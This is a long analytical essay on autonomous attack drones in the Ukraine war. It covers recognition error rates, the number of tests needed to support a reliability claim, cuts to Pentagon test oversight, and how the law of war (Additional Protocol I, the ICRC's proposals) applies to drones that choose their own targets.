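Russia may be well past the experimental stage. In October 2026 Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that dozens of drones able to find targets by themselves appeared near Zaporizhzhia every day, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. His claim is harder to assess than the July strike, because detecting a drone in flight doesn't show whether a person or the drone will choose its target. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces in occupied Crimea were also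 testing systems that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

### What human approval would have changed

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia happened because somebody sent drones to a petrol station, software probably chose an object there as its target, and a drone flew into a wall.

People, not software, chose the station as part of a campaign. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 7, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) reports strikes on petrol stations in several regions in late June, including Zaporizhzhia. The governor of Sumy region counted 13 such attacks there that month and called them a systematic effort to disrupt fuel supplies. The law of war determines whether a particular petrol station can ever be a lawful target, but an officer in the same chain of command would presumably have approved this attack if asked.

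Requiring an operator's approval might have changed which object the drone attacked. An operator watching the camera would have had a last chance to notice people nearby and turn the drone away. But the operator would have had to want to spare them, and the Russian operators in Kherson attacked civilians they could see through their cameras. If the operator had confirmed the propane tanks as the target, the attack would still have gone ahead.

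The collision is the part that approval was least likely to prevent. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. A person who approved the tanks and then left the flying to software would have sent the drone into the same wall. A pilot steering by hand might have missed the building, but only to continue to the station, and a hit on full propane tanks could have killed more people than the wall did. (A bomber doesn't have to fly into its target, so it has less reason to come down among buildings.)

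Human approval alone would therefore probably not have saved the three people. A rule against attacking petrol stations in a city would have saved them if the Russian army had obeyed it. This makes the Zaporizhzhia attack a poor test of autonomy for an army that tries to spare civilians. Such an army might send a drone after fuel trucks in a depot it believes is empty. An operator who saw families sheltering there would call off the attack, but software with a profile for fuel trucks might detect a truck and continue.

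### Jamming, pilots and speed

The best military argument for dropping human approval is that the drone would no longer need a radio link. Hindustan Times notes that without this link, there is no control signal to jam and the drone doesn't give away its operator's position. Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets, so hiding their positions could save lives on the side that uses the drones. Dropping approval could also reduce the number of pilots an army needs, though crews would still have to prepare and launch the aircraft.

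Terminal guidance already provides part of this benefit, but letting the software pick the target also helps when contact fails before a pilot has marked one. Suppose 40 of 100 bomber flights lose contact that early. If 75% of the other 60 succeed, that makes 45 successes. If the 40 drones that lost contact search for targets themselves instead of going home, and half of them hit a valid one, the total rises to 65. If another two of the 40 hit the wrong thing, that is one wrong strike for every ten extra successes. A commander could reasonably accept that rate where the wrong thing would be a burnt-out tank, but not on a road that buses use. The 40, the half and the two are invented, and none of the cases above supplies real figures for them.

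In a New York Times article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said that Ukraine had to field large numbers of AI-powered drones quickly or risk defeat. He also said that the government was encouraging "every stage of autonomy". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told Kakissis that enemy systems could decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days", and that Ukraine would lose if it refused to use AI for decisions when its enemy did. A person still chooses the targets for his company's drones.

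Speed is a good reason to let an interceptor such as Octopus act without approval, but a weaker one for a bomber. Waiting two minutes for approval makes a 15-minute outward trip 13% longer, and some targets will escape in that time. But the microseconds that software saves make little difference to an aircraft that slow, and a commander who takes hours to approve a strike could start by speeding up her own approval procedures.

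Kramer also reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI, because a weapon that can check what it is about to hit is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb that falls on whatever is there. As with terminal guidance, this argument is more persuasive if the bomber replaces artillery than if it replaces a pilot watching through a camera or enables an attack that nobody would otherwise have tried.

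### Unpredictability and no recall

The ICRC (2019) objects mainly to unpredictability, which grows as the surroundings or the task become more complex and as the weapon is allowed to operate over a wider area and for longer. Limits set before launch are meant to contain that growth. Boulanin and colleagues say only that such limits can reduce unpredictability or at least compensate for it.

Some of the warnings come from Ukrainian commanders, whose side most needs the technology. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told Kramer that machines deciding to strike are "a risk for the whole world". Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said "humanity is losing control", while admitting that this was a subjective view, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. He was speaking broadly about AI in war, not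 assessing bombers that operate within well-set limits. Mako worries that armies will automate in response to one another until fighting escalates faster than anyone can calm it. He also points out that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. If a bomber doesn't return, the recordings it carries are lost too.

Without a link, commanders also cannot recall the drone. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch, or scouts discover that the "launchers" are farm machinery, commanders may know that the attack is a mistake but be unable to stop it. Requiring the drone to stay in contact until it releases the bomb would solve this, but, as with terminal guidance, the drone would return with its bomb unused whenever the link was down.

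The expert interviewed by UNN warned that the same problem threatens the army's own soldiers. A patrol walking at five kilometres an hour covers about two kilometres in the 25 minutes between launch and the end of a ten-minute window. To be safe, a commander would have to keep her troops at least that far outside the permitted area, or know exactly where each of them was going. Near a front line where positions change hands, that could rule out many of the places she would most want to send the drone.

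## Recognition errors and what testing can show

Even when a commander limits a drone to one kind of vehicle in one wood, its software must still tell that vehicle from everything else there. The software can mark a hay trailer as a rocket launcher, and this false alarm may kill a farmer. It can also miss a real launcher parked under the trees, leaving it free to fire, perhaps on a town. Both errors matter even when a person approves every bomb, because a pilot who relies on the software will look mainly at what it marks.

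### Fewer missed targets, more false alarms

Recognition software typically gives each object a score for how much it resembles a target and flags every object that scores above a threshold. Some tractors score higher than some half-hidden tanks, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Lowering the threshold flags more of the tanks but also more of the tractors.

The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical road with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles. It assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that at one possible threshold the system detects 95% of the military vehicles and flags 2% of the civilian ones.

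| Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military vehicles missed, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.5% | 0.1 | 84 |
| 95% | 2% | 0.5 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.8% | 1 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold to find 99% of military vehicles instead of 95% finds, on average, less than half a vehicle more and adds 64 false alarms. Better software or a sharper picture can reduce both missed targets and false alarms, because it moves the scores of targets and non-targets further apart. But a developer who reports only that a new version misses fewer targets may just have lowered the threshold.

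The best threshold depends on what happens after the software flags something. A low threshold may be sensible if a pilot has plenty of time to check every flag and dismiss false alarms such as tractors, but it would be reckless if the drone attacks whatever it flags. Missed targets also matter less for a bomber than for a one-way drone, because a bomber can try again.

Anyone judging a recognition system needs to know both what share of military vehicles it misses and what share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags, because a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. On a hypothetical road with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, software that finds 95% of the military vehicles and flags 2% of the civilian ones classifies 98% of all vehicles correctly. Software that never flags anything gets 99% right, even though it finds no military vehicles.

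They also need to know whether the error rate is per picture or per vehicle, because a drone's camera takes many pictures of the same vehicle as it flies past. If the 2% applied to each picture, and the errors were independent, ten pictures would produce at least one false alarm 18% of the time. Successive pictures of one vehicle are nearly identical, so the true figure would be lower, but the two rates can still differ greatly.

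### What developers and armies have published

Published figures mostly describe how far away the software can recognise something. Bondar's study for CSIS reports that this distance grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to as much as two kilometres in the best conditions. Her key findings don't include the share of targets missed or the share of civilian objects flagged as targets. Knowing the distance at which the software first identifies an object is useful to a pilot facing jamming, but it doesn't measure how often the identification is right.

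The Ukrainian defence ministry's test of September 2026 counted hits on a vehicle that a pilot had already picked. A drone that would have locked onto a bus just as readily could have passed, so the test doesn't show how often drones misidentify targets.

Bondar's study reports that recognition software sees through decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It also attributes Ukraine's slow progress partly to sensors that malfunction in harsh weather and to difficulty tracking camouflaged or fast-moving targets. Both can be true, since software may detect something a tired soldier overlooks and still fail on an object unlike any it was trained on. The favourable claim deserves more caution because a Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot.

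Bad weather, camouflage and decoys cause different errors. Bad weather removes detail from the image, so the software may miss a real target or report a false one. Camouflage mostly causes missed targets. Decoys cause false alarms, which may only waste a bomb if the decoy is in an empty field but may kill people if it is beside a house.

Unfamiliar places are probably the most dangerous, because the crew may see no sign of a problem. Software trained on data from one region in summer may encounter different farm machinery, different buses and snow elsewhere. It will still give each object a score, and that score may be high even for a type of vehicle that was not in its training data. A unit that moves 300 kilometres along the front could therefore be using software with unknown error rates, even though the software is unchanged.

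### When targets are rare

Even when error rates are low, most strikes can hit civilian vehicles if these far outnumber the targets. In a hypothetical example, software correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. It is used on a busy road with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, then at a military depot with 90 military and 10 civilian vehicles. In each place, a person checks the flagged vehicles and rejects half of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the true targets.

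| | Busy road | Depot |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 9.5 | 85.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Military share of everything flagged | 32% | 99.8% |
| Military share after the person's check | 48% | 99.9% |

On the road, the software mistakes only one civilian vehicle in fifty for a military one, yet about two in three flagged vehicles are civilian. Civilian vehicles are so common there that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the military vehicles flagged correctly, even though the software catches nearly all of those. The share of flagged vehicles that are military is 32% on the road and 99.8% at the depot, so a critic could quote the first figure and a manufacturer the second, and both would be accurate.

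Odds make it easier to compare the effect of the place with the effect of the software. The odds that a flagged vehicle is military are:

odds before the flag × (share of military vehicles flagged ÷ share of civilian vehicles flagged)

The fraction is 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5. On the road the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 47.5 brings them to about 1 to 2. At the depot they start at 9 to 1 and end at about 428 to 1. Moving the drone from the road to the depot improves the odds 891-fold, far more than the 47.5-fold improvement from the software.

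*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, for military AI in general, one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and the context and limits of its use usually matter more. Certifying a recognition system as "95% reliable" is nearly meaningless without specifying where that figure applies.

A commander can turn the formula round to choose an area. If at least 95% of flagged vehicles must be military, she needs at least two military vehicles for every five civilian ones in the area. For 99%, she needs slightly more than two military vehicles for each civilian one. Few inhabited places would qualify. (All of this treats "military" as something visible, when a vehicle's appearance and its legal status can differ.)

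The mix of vehicles may also change after the commander has estimated it. Suppose the 90 military vehicles leave the depot while the bomber is on its way and the 10 civilian ones stay. Any vehicle the software flags will then be civilian, and there is an 18% chance that it flags at least one. The report that made the depot seem safe is now out of date, even though the software works as well as before.

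### What a weak human check adds

The human check in the example is well worth doing because it prevents about ten wrong strikes on the road and loses, on average, half a valid target. About ten of the 19 vehicles that pass the check are still civilian, and an army could truthfully announce that a human had approved all 19 attacks.

This person's review multiplies the odds that a flagged vehicle is a real target by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, which does little to offset the road's starting odds of 1 to 99. To bring the civilian share of approved targets down to 5%, the person would have to reject nearly 98% of the false alarms instead of 50%. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong suggestion about 8% of the time. If a pilot approved the same share of false alarms here, about 15% of the approved vehicles would be civilian. The comparison is rough, but it suggests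 that even people who resist automation bias fairly well can't make up for a badly chosen area.

Half may also be too generous. The example assumes that the person is equally likely to spot every false alarm, but a trailer that looks enough like a launcher to fool the software may fool the pilot too, especially if both see the same blurred picture. A second look at the same frame adds much less than information the software didn't have, such as a scout's report or several minutes of watching who gets out of the vehicle.

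The human check barely changes the percentages at the depot, but a pilot may still notice that the depot has become a shelter, which error rates for vehicles would not measure.

### How many tests support a claim

A manufacturer that claims 99% reliability has to test the system often enough for a worse one to fail. Let *R* be the chance that the system does the right thing in one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. Testers who want 95% confidence need *n* large enough that a system with reliability *R* would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect run. Solving for *n* gives:

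n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up.

| Reliability to be supported | Tests needed at 95% confidence, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate requires about ten times as many tests. Requiring 99.9% reliability is reasonable, since it would still allow ten failures in 10,000 bomb releases.

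The formula also shows that a few successes prove little. A company whose drones hit the vehicle in all three attempts in Ukraine's September test has shown only that they are at least 37% reliable, at 95% confidence. For the single successful bombing on the Swedish test range, the minimum is 5%. Both systems may be far more reliable, but these tests are too small to show it.

A trial can continue after a failure, but it then needs more tests. Supporting 99% reliability takes 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one, and 628 with two. Testers have to set the number of tests and allowed failures beforehand. If they instead dismiss each failure as a fluke and restart the count, a drone that is exactly 99% reliable has about a 40% chance of completing at least one perfect run of 299 in ten tries.

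Manufacturers can also fairly object that a strict test delays some good weapons, and that the delay may lead to deaths. A drone with a true reliability of 99.5% fails half as often as the standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure.

Bombers are easier to test than one-way drones because they can drop a dummy bomb and fly back. If one test team makes ten flights a day, it would need 30 days for 299 flights and 300 days for 2,995. More teams would shorten that, but no army could fly three thousand tests in the few days between a complaint from the front and the release of a new version.

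### Tests that resemble the battlefield

The formula uses the number of tests and assumes that they represent real missions. If all 299 flights cross the same dry field at noon, the result applies only to those conditions. If no civilian vehicle ever appears, the tests measure how often the drone finds its target but not how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for one, no matter how many flights succeed.

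The Department of Defense requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work in realistic surroundings against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. Testers are supposed to look for unanticipated behaviour as well. Meeting these requirements means testing a very large number of situations. Four kinds of weather, three landscapes, three distances and the presence or absence of camouflage already make 72 combinations. With 299 flights, each combination gets about four, and four successes in four flights support a reliability of only 47% for that combination.

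The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees whether new weapons work in combat conditions, writes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". The office relies partly on design of experiments, a statistical method in which testers vary several conditions at once, so that the same flights show the separate effects of, for example, snow and distance. This saves many flights, but it works only if the testers haven't left out an important combined effect, and snow and distance might cause serious errors only when they occur together.

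Simulation can supply the missing situations, because a computer can run thousands of artificial scenes in the time a crew needs to prepare one flight. DOT&E wants testers to keep comparing a simulation's predictions with physical tests, because a simulation with unrealistic snow does not measure performance in real snow. If the simulated vehicles come from the same pictures developers used to train the recognition software, the software will appear to recognize everything, and the test will miss the objects likely to confuse it.

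Recordings from real flights provide better data on false alarms, and returning bombers bring back more of them every night. If reviewers check 990 civilian vehicles in the recordings and find that the software flagged 20 of them, its actual false-alarm rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. Missed targets are much harder to count. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, reviewers would need to examine nearly 30,000 vehicles to find 299 military ones, and both the reviewers and the software may miss a well-hidden launcher.

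Testing the software alone also leaves out the person using it. DOT&E plans to keep measuring the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use new weapons, and notes that surveys are often the only way to measure them. A survey can show that pilots feel rushed, but testers can learn how many false alarms pilots approve only by planting errors.

### Each update reopens the question

Retraining recognition software rarely affects only the objects its developers had in mind, so earlier test results may not hold for the new version. Suppose a drone passes 299 realistic tests, and a week later its developers retrain the software because it keeps missing a new kind of launcher. The retrained software may detect the launcher but also start flagging a type of lorry that the tested version did not flag.

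According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy requires a weapon whose operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The Department of Defense prefers to use automated tools, such as simulation, for this testing where feasible. Some changes to how the weapon moves between operating states may require a new operational test of the whole system. If senior officials have already approved an autonomous weapon, a substantial change in its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can also require them to review it again. Moving an approved bomber from the desert to a city could therefore require a new review even if its software stayed the same.

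The same policy requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon, that developers can reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour soon after somebody discovers it. It would be irresponsible to keep flying a version known to mistake ambulances for trucks while waiting a year for tests to finish.

Bondar reports that Ukrainian companies favour small recognition models that they can retrain quickly, and that these models need a continuous supply of fresh data because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. As the Russians adapt, an old version becomes less reliable, even if it once tested well. Refusing to update is therefore also a risk, and a Ukrainian commander would be right to object to a rule that assumed older software was safer.

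Suppose, again for illustration, that enemy adaptation and a change of season reduce the share of military vehicles found from 95% to 80% and raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%. On the busy road, the share of flagged vehicles that are military would fall from 32% to 14%. An update that restored the old performance would cut the number of civilian vehicles flagged for each military one from about six to about two, but a test would be needed to confirm that it had done so.

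A quick retest can catch some of the errors that a software update introduces. Developers can run each new version overnight on thousands of recorded scenes and compare its errors with those of the old version. They should keep those scenes out of the training data, or the software may do well only because it was trained on them. Updates usually respond to something the enemy has just started doing, which the older recordings don't show.

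How an army handles the remaining uncertainty can depend on whether a person approves every bomb. If so, a unit could fly the new version after a short retest and use the pilots' decisions and the recordings to find its faults, provided the pilots have time to check. Nobody makes that check when a drone attacks without approval, so such a drone should either wait for a fuller test or keep the version that has passed one. This would slow updates to the most autonomous drones when their supporters most want speed, but it would help the army find new false alarms before a drone bombs something it has mistaken for a target.

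### Fewer people to oversee American tests

The United States has detailed rules for testing autonomous weapons, but it has sharply reduced the office that helps enforce them, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a series of failures, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. For autonomous weapons, the office oversees the standards for realistic tests, retesting after changes, and collecting data once a weapon is in service. How much further testing a new version must undergo can depend on the director's instructions.

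In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the original posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the loss of staff was somewhat smaller than the cut in posts. The number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit that Congress requested from the Government Accountability Office. The land warfare group had gone from 19 posts before the cut to five in January, and the air warfare group from 14 to six.

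The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. That still leaves nearly four programmes for each of the 45 posts, up from about two before, and some of the posts are administrative. The cuts don't explain every removal. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists reasons including completed tests, cancellations, mergers and decisions that a programme no longer needed oversight.

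GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to assess, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times reports gaps in knowledge of electronic warfare. These gaps matter because electronic warfare includes jamming, the main reason for giving bombers more autonomy.

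Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year. He defended the wider policy in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because a soldier without a drone is also at risk, and slow testing can leave him without one for another year. But if testers miss a recognition fault, such as a tendency to raise false alarms, the aircraft is deployed with it and the acquisition risk becomes an operational one. GAO identified a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

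Cheap bombers may largely escape the office's oversight anyway. It approves test plans for major programmes and for others it has specifically taken on, and it would presumably oversee a $32 million order for prototypes only if it chose to take it on. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", one of the Pentagon's fast tracks. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use that track to avoid certain tests. On paper, an autonomous bomber would still need realistic testing, because the Department of Defense requires it whatever the purchasing route and whether or not DOT&E oversees the weapon, but the service buying the drone may be the only one checking.

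Congress's defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats and critics of the cuts, argued in a letter published by Warren's office (2026) that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. They also wrote that it had carried out none of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December 2025. Those recommendations called for involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds, which would suit software that changes every few weeks. According to GAO, the Pentagon had fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

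By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from public view, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to open them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is reasonable for a table showing the weather in which a drone fails to recognise a tank, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how many tests the drone flew, whether there were civilian vehicles on the range, and whether anyone tested the version now in service.

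## What the law of war requires of the attacker

A commander can learn from test results how often a drone's software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Whether she may lawfully send the drone also depends on what the target is, who is near it and what other weapons she could use. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), points out that these rules impose duties on combatants, not machines. The ICRC agrees that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful.

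### Three duties and who owes them

Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires armies to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature, and a hotel may become a military objective while troops are staying in it. Article 51 protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and Article 41 protects soldiers who are surrendering or are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. In cases of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person, or an object such as a house, is civilian under Articles 50(1) and 52(3).

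Proportionality limits attacks even on military targets. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, even if the outcome was different.

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires them to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A ranking by military value alone, like the one in the Swedish demonstration, would leave out the danger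 to civilians.

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are not, but the three duties still bind them. The ICRC explains that the same rules exist in customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding, and that they also apply in civil wars. The US military's law of war manual contains all three duties, although it requires "feasible precautions" where the protocol requires "all feasible precautions".

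Article 36 also requires a state to determine, when it develops or buys a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty binds states outside the protocol. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy.

### Who judges, and when

The table applies the three duties to the four ways of using a bomber.

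| Arrangement | Is the target military? | Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Can anyone cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every bomb | The operator judges from live video and the briefing, seconds before release | The operator or an officer judges from the same picture | Yes, until release |
| Software finishes the attack | The pilot judges when marking the target, perhaps two minutes before release | The pilot judges at the same moment, from further away | Yes, until release, if the link works |
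| One person supervises several bombers, with a veto | The commander approves a profile before launch, and the supervisor may check what the software has found | The commander estimates it for the whole area, and the supervisor may see who is nearby | Yes, if the link works and the supervisor looks in time |
| Limits set before launch | The commander judges in advance everything that might fit the profile | The commander judges in advance from maps, reports and likely movements | No, though the software may stop under preset conditions |

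The first two rows cause little disagreement. The United States sees no new legal problem when software only helps a weapon hit the target a person chose, provided it does so reliably. The ICRC's definition of autonomy excludes "locking on" to a chosen target.

The last two rows raise the question of when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because a person can make the required judgments only before the system starts choosing targets. The American paper argues that activating a weapon may not be an "attack" at all. Taken alone, this could leave the commander's decision outside the rules on attacks, because the attack would begin only after she had made it. But under the paper's approach, she is still expected to weigh the risk to civilians before activation. In practice, the two positions differ on how much risk she may accept. The ICRC's rule requires her to assess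 every possible strike in advance, and none of them may be unlawful. Under the American paper's approach, she could activate the weapon if it selects military targets reliably enough and the remaining risk to civilians is not excessive.

The duty to cancel is weak in the third row because it applies only when it "becomes apparent" that something is wrong, and a supervisor watching another screen will not notice. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible, and that designers must let users monitor the weapon and intervene. On this view, a commander who gives one supervisor too many bombers may have failed to take precautions before any of them finds a target.

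Article 57 also affects what a bomber should do when it loses contact. The article requires "feasible" precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so an attacker doesn't need a way to recall every weapon. However, the ICRC argues that an attacker may have to choose another weapon or method if it would allow a person to intervene and reduce civilian harm. This argument is stronger for a bomber than for a one-way drone because a bomber can carry its bomb home. A commander who sets her bombers to continue without contact near a village would need a good reason for not setting them to return.

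### A tank, a wounded soldier and a white flag

A target profile can describe a tank by its hull, turret and heat. A camera can detect a man lying in a field, but his legal protection depends on whether he is unconscious, taking cover or aiming a rifle. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier putting down his weapon to surrender and another preparing to shoulder his. A sensor could register much the same movement from both, yet only the second soldier is a lawful target. A wounded man may also be moving, either waving incoherently or heading towards the enemy's lines in search of help.

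States disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. A civilian's protection from attack can also depend on motive, which a camera cannot record. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy may be taking part in the fighting.

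An army could write a target profile that excludes anybody who is lying down or has both hands raised. This would spare many wounded soldiers, but it would also spare healthy ones who lie down when they hear a drone, so commanders would soon want the exclusion removed. Without it, the army might breach Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Hitoshi Nasu, a legal scholar whom the ICRC cites, argues that using autonomous weapons that can't identify and spare wounded or surrendering soldiers would violate that prohibition. The ICRC sees the greatest danger in swarms, which might strike soldiers who are already wounded.

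Vehicles are easier to describe, but the problem remains. A tank whose crew has just climbed out with raised hands still fits the profile of a tank. Some armies' armoured ambulances, which the law also protects, are built on the same hull as their troop carriers.

### A proportionality judgment goes stale

The commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of destroying the target. Both can change after launch, since more civilians may come near the target and the advantage of destroying it may shrink. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, explains that attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

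Suppose a rocket launcher is parked in a side street. The commander estimates a 90% chance that the street will be empty when the bomber arrives and a 10% chance that a bomb would kill 20 people there, so the expected number of deaths is two. Suppose also that two deaths would not be excessive for this launcher but 20 clearly would be. (The law sets no such numbers.) The attack would be acceptable if judged by expected deaths, but it fails the ICRC's test because one of the foreseeable strikes would be unlawful.

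An operator watching at the moment of release doesn't need to rely on the average. In 100 such missions, a drone that attacks regardless of who is in the street would drop 100 bombs and kill 200 civilians on average. If an operator could see everyone in the street and called off the attacks that would kill civilians, the drone would drop about 90 bombs, kill no civilians and return with the other ten. It could try those attacks again later. Real operators would miss some people, especially indoors, so some civilians might still die.

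The military advantage can disappear just as quickly. If five bombers attack five fuel trucks to stop an enemy advance, and the enemy calls off the advance after the second strike, the last three strikes gain much less. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole" instead of bomb by bomb. The ICRC accepts that strikes on several radars may count together if they are meant to disable one air-defence system, but the attack must have defined limits. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a bomber that destroys whichever trucks it finds.

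### The same bomber in two places

A hypothetical bomber takes 15 minutes to arrive and then has 10 minutes to attack one vehicle that fits its target profile, which includes tanks and trucks. The same design could be used in two places. In the first, scouts have found an armoured column on an open plain, far from any house or public road. In the second, soldiers have been using a delivery truck in a town.

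| Question | Armoured column on the plain | Truck in the town |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it a military objective? | Its nature, which won't change during the flight | Its use by soldiers, which may end before the bomber arrives |
| What else could fit the profile? | An armoured ambulance, or a vehicle whose crew is surrendering | Any similar truck, including one carrying people who are fleeing |
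| How much civilian harm can the commander expect? | Probably none, if the plain stays empty | It depends on the minute and on damage to nearby homes, water or power |
| What precautions can she take? | A small area, a recent scouting report and a short window | Live checking of the truck and the street, or a different time or weapon |

All four arrangements could be lawful against the column. Even without a supervisor, the attack nearly meets the conditions the ICRC would set for autonomous weapons, though the possible presence of an ambulance is a reason to keep a supervisor.

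In the town, having an operator approve each bomb may be lawful if the operator can establish that soldiers are still using the truck and that the bomb won't cause excessive harm. Terminal guidance is riskier because the street can change after the pilot marks the truck. A supervisor with a veto would have to check the truck and the street on every attack, which is nearly as much work as approving each one. If the bomber chooses its target alone and the commander could reasonably expect other trucks to trigger it, the ICRC would classify the attack as indiscriminate, which Article 51(4) prohibits.

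The American paper has no such rule for towns, but its own criteria would also be difficult to meet. In discussing when a person may rely on software's assessment of a target, it considers the rate of false positives, whether other information supports the assessment, and how urgent the decision is. A low false-alarm rate isn't enough where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones, and a commander whose drone needs 15 minutes to arrive will rarely be able to plead urgency. (The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia raises the same issue as the truck, since a petrol station is not military by nature.)

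### What a weapons review can settle

In an Article 36 review, the reviewer has to assess whether this bomber would be lawful in the ways the armed forces normally expect to use it. The reviewer could approve it for open country but forbid unsupervised use in towns. The United States similarly warns that using a weapon in ways its developers never tested may create unexpected problems.

The reviewer therefore needs error rates for each setting. According to the ICRC, a change that affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review. An army that retrains its recognition software every few weeks would need lawyers working alongside its testers.

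Article 36 leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon. States also disagree about what existing law requires, so two conscientious reviewers could study the same test results and reach different conclusions. This is one of the ICRC's better reasons for wanting specific rules.

### The bans the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits of the kind a commander sets before launch. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks negotiators to restore a rule they had removed from their draft. The rule would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. As an example of a target the rule would exclude, the paper describes a civilian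 bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike.

The bus is a persuasive example because better recognition software wouldn't solve the problem. A drone might identify the right bus and still attack it an hour too late. The proposed rule would also restrict armies less than it seems to, since they could still attack a bus full of soldiers if a person chose it as the target. The rule would mainly prevent attacks where jamming had cut off the operator before anyone could choose a target.

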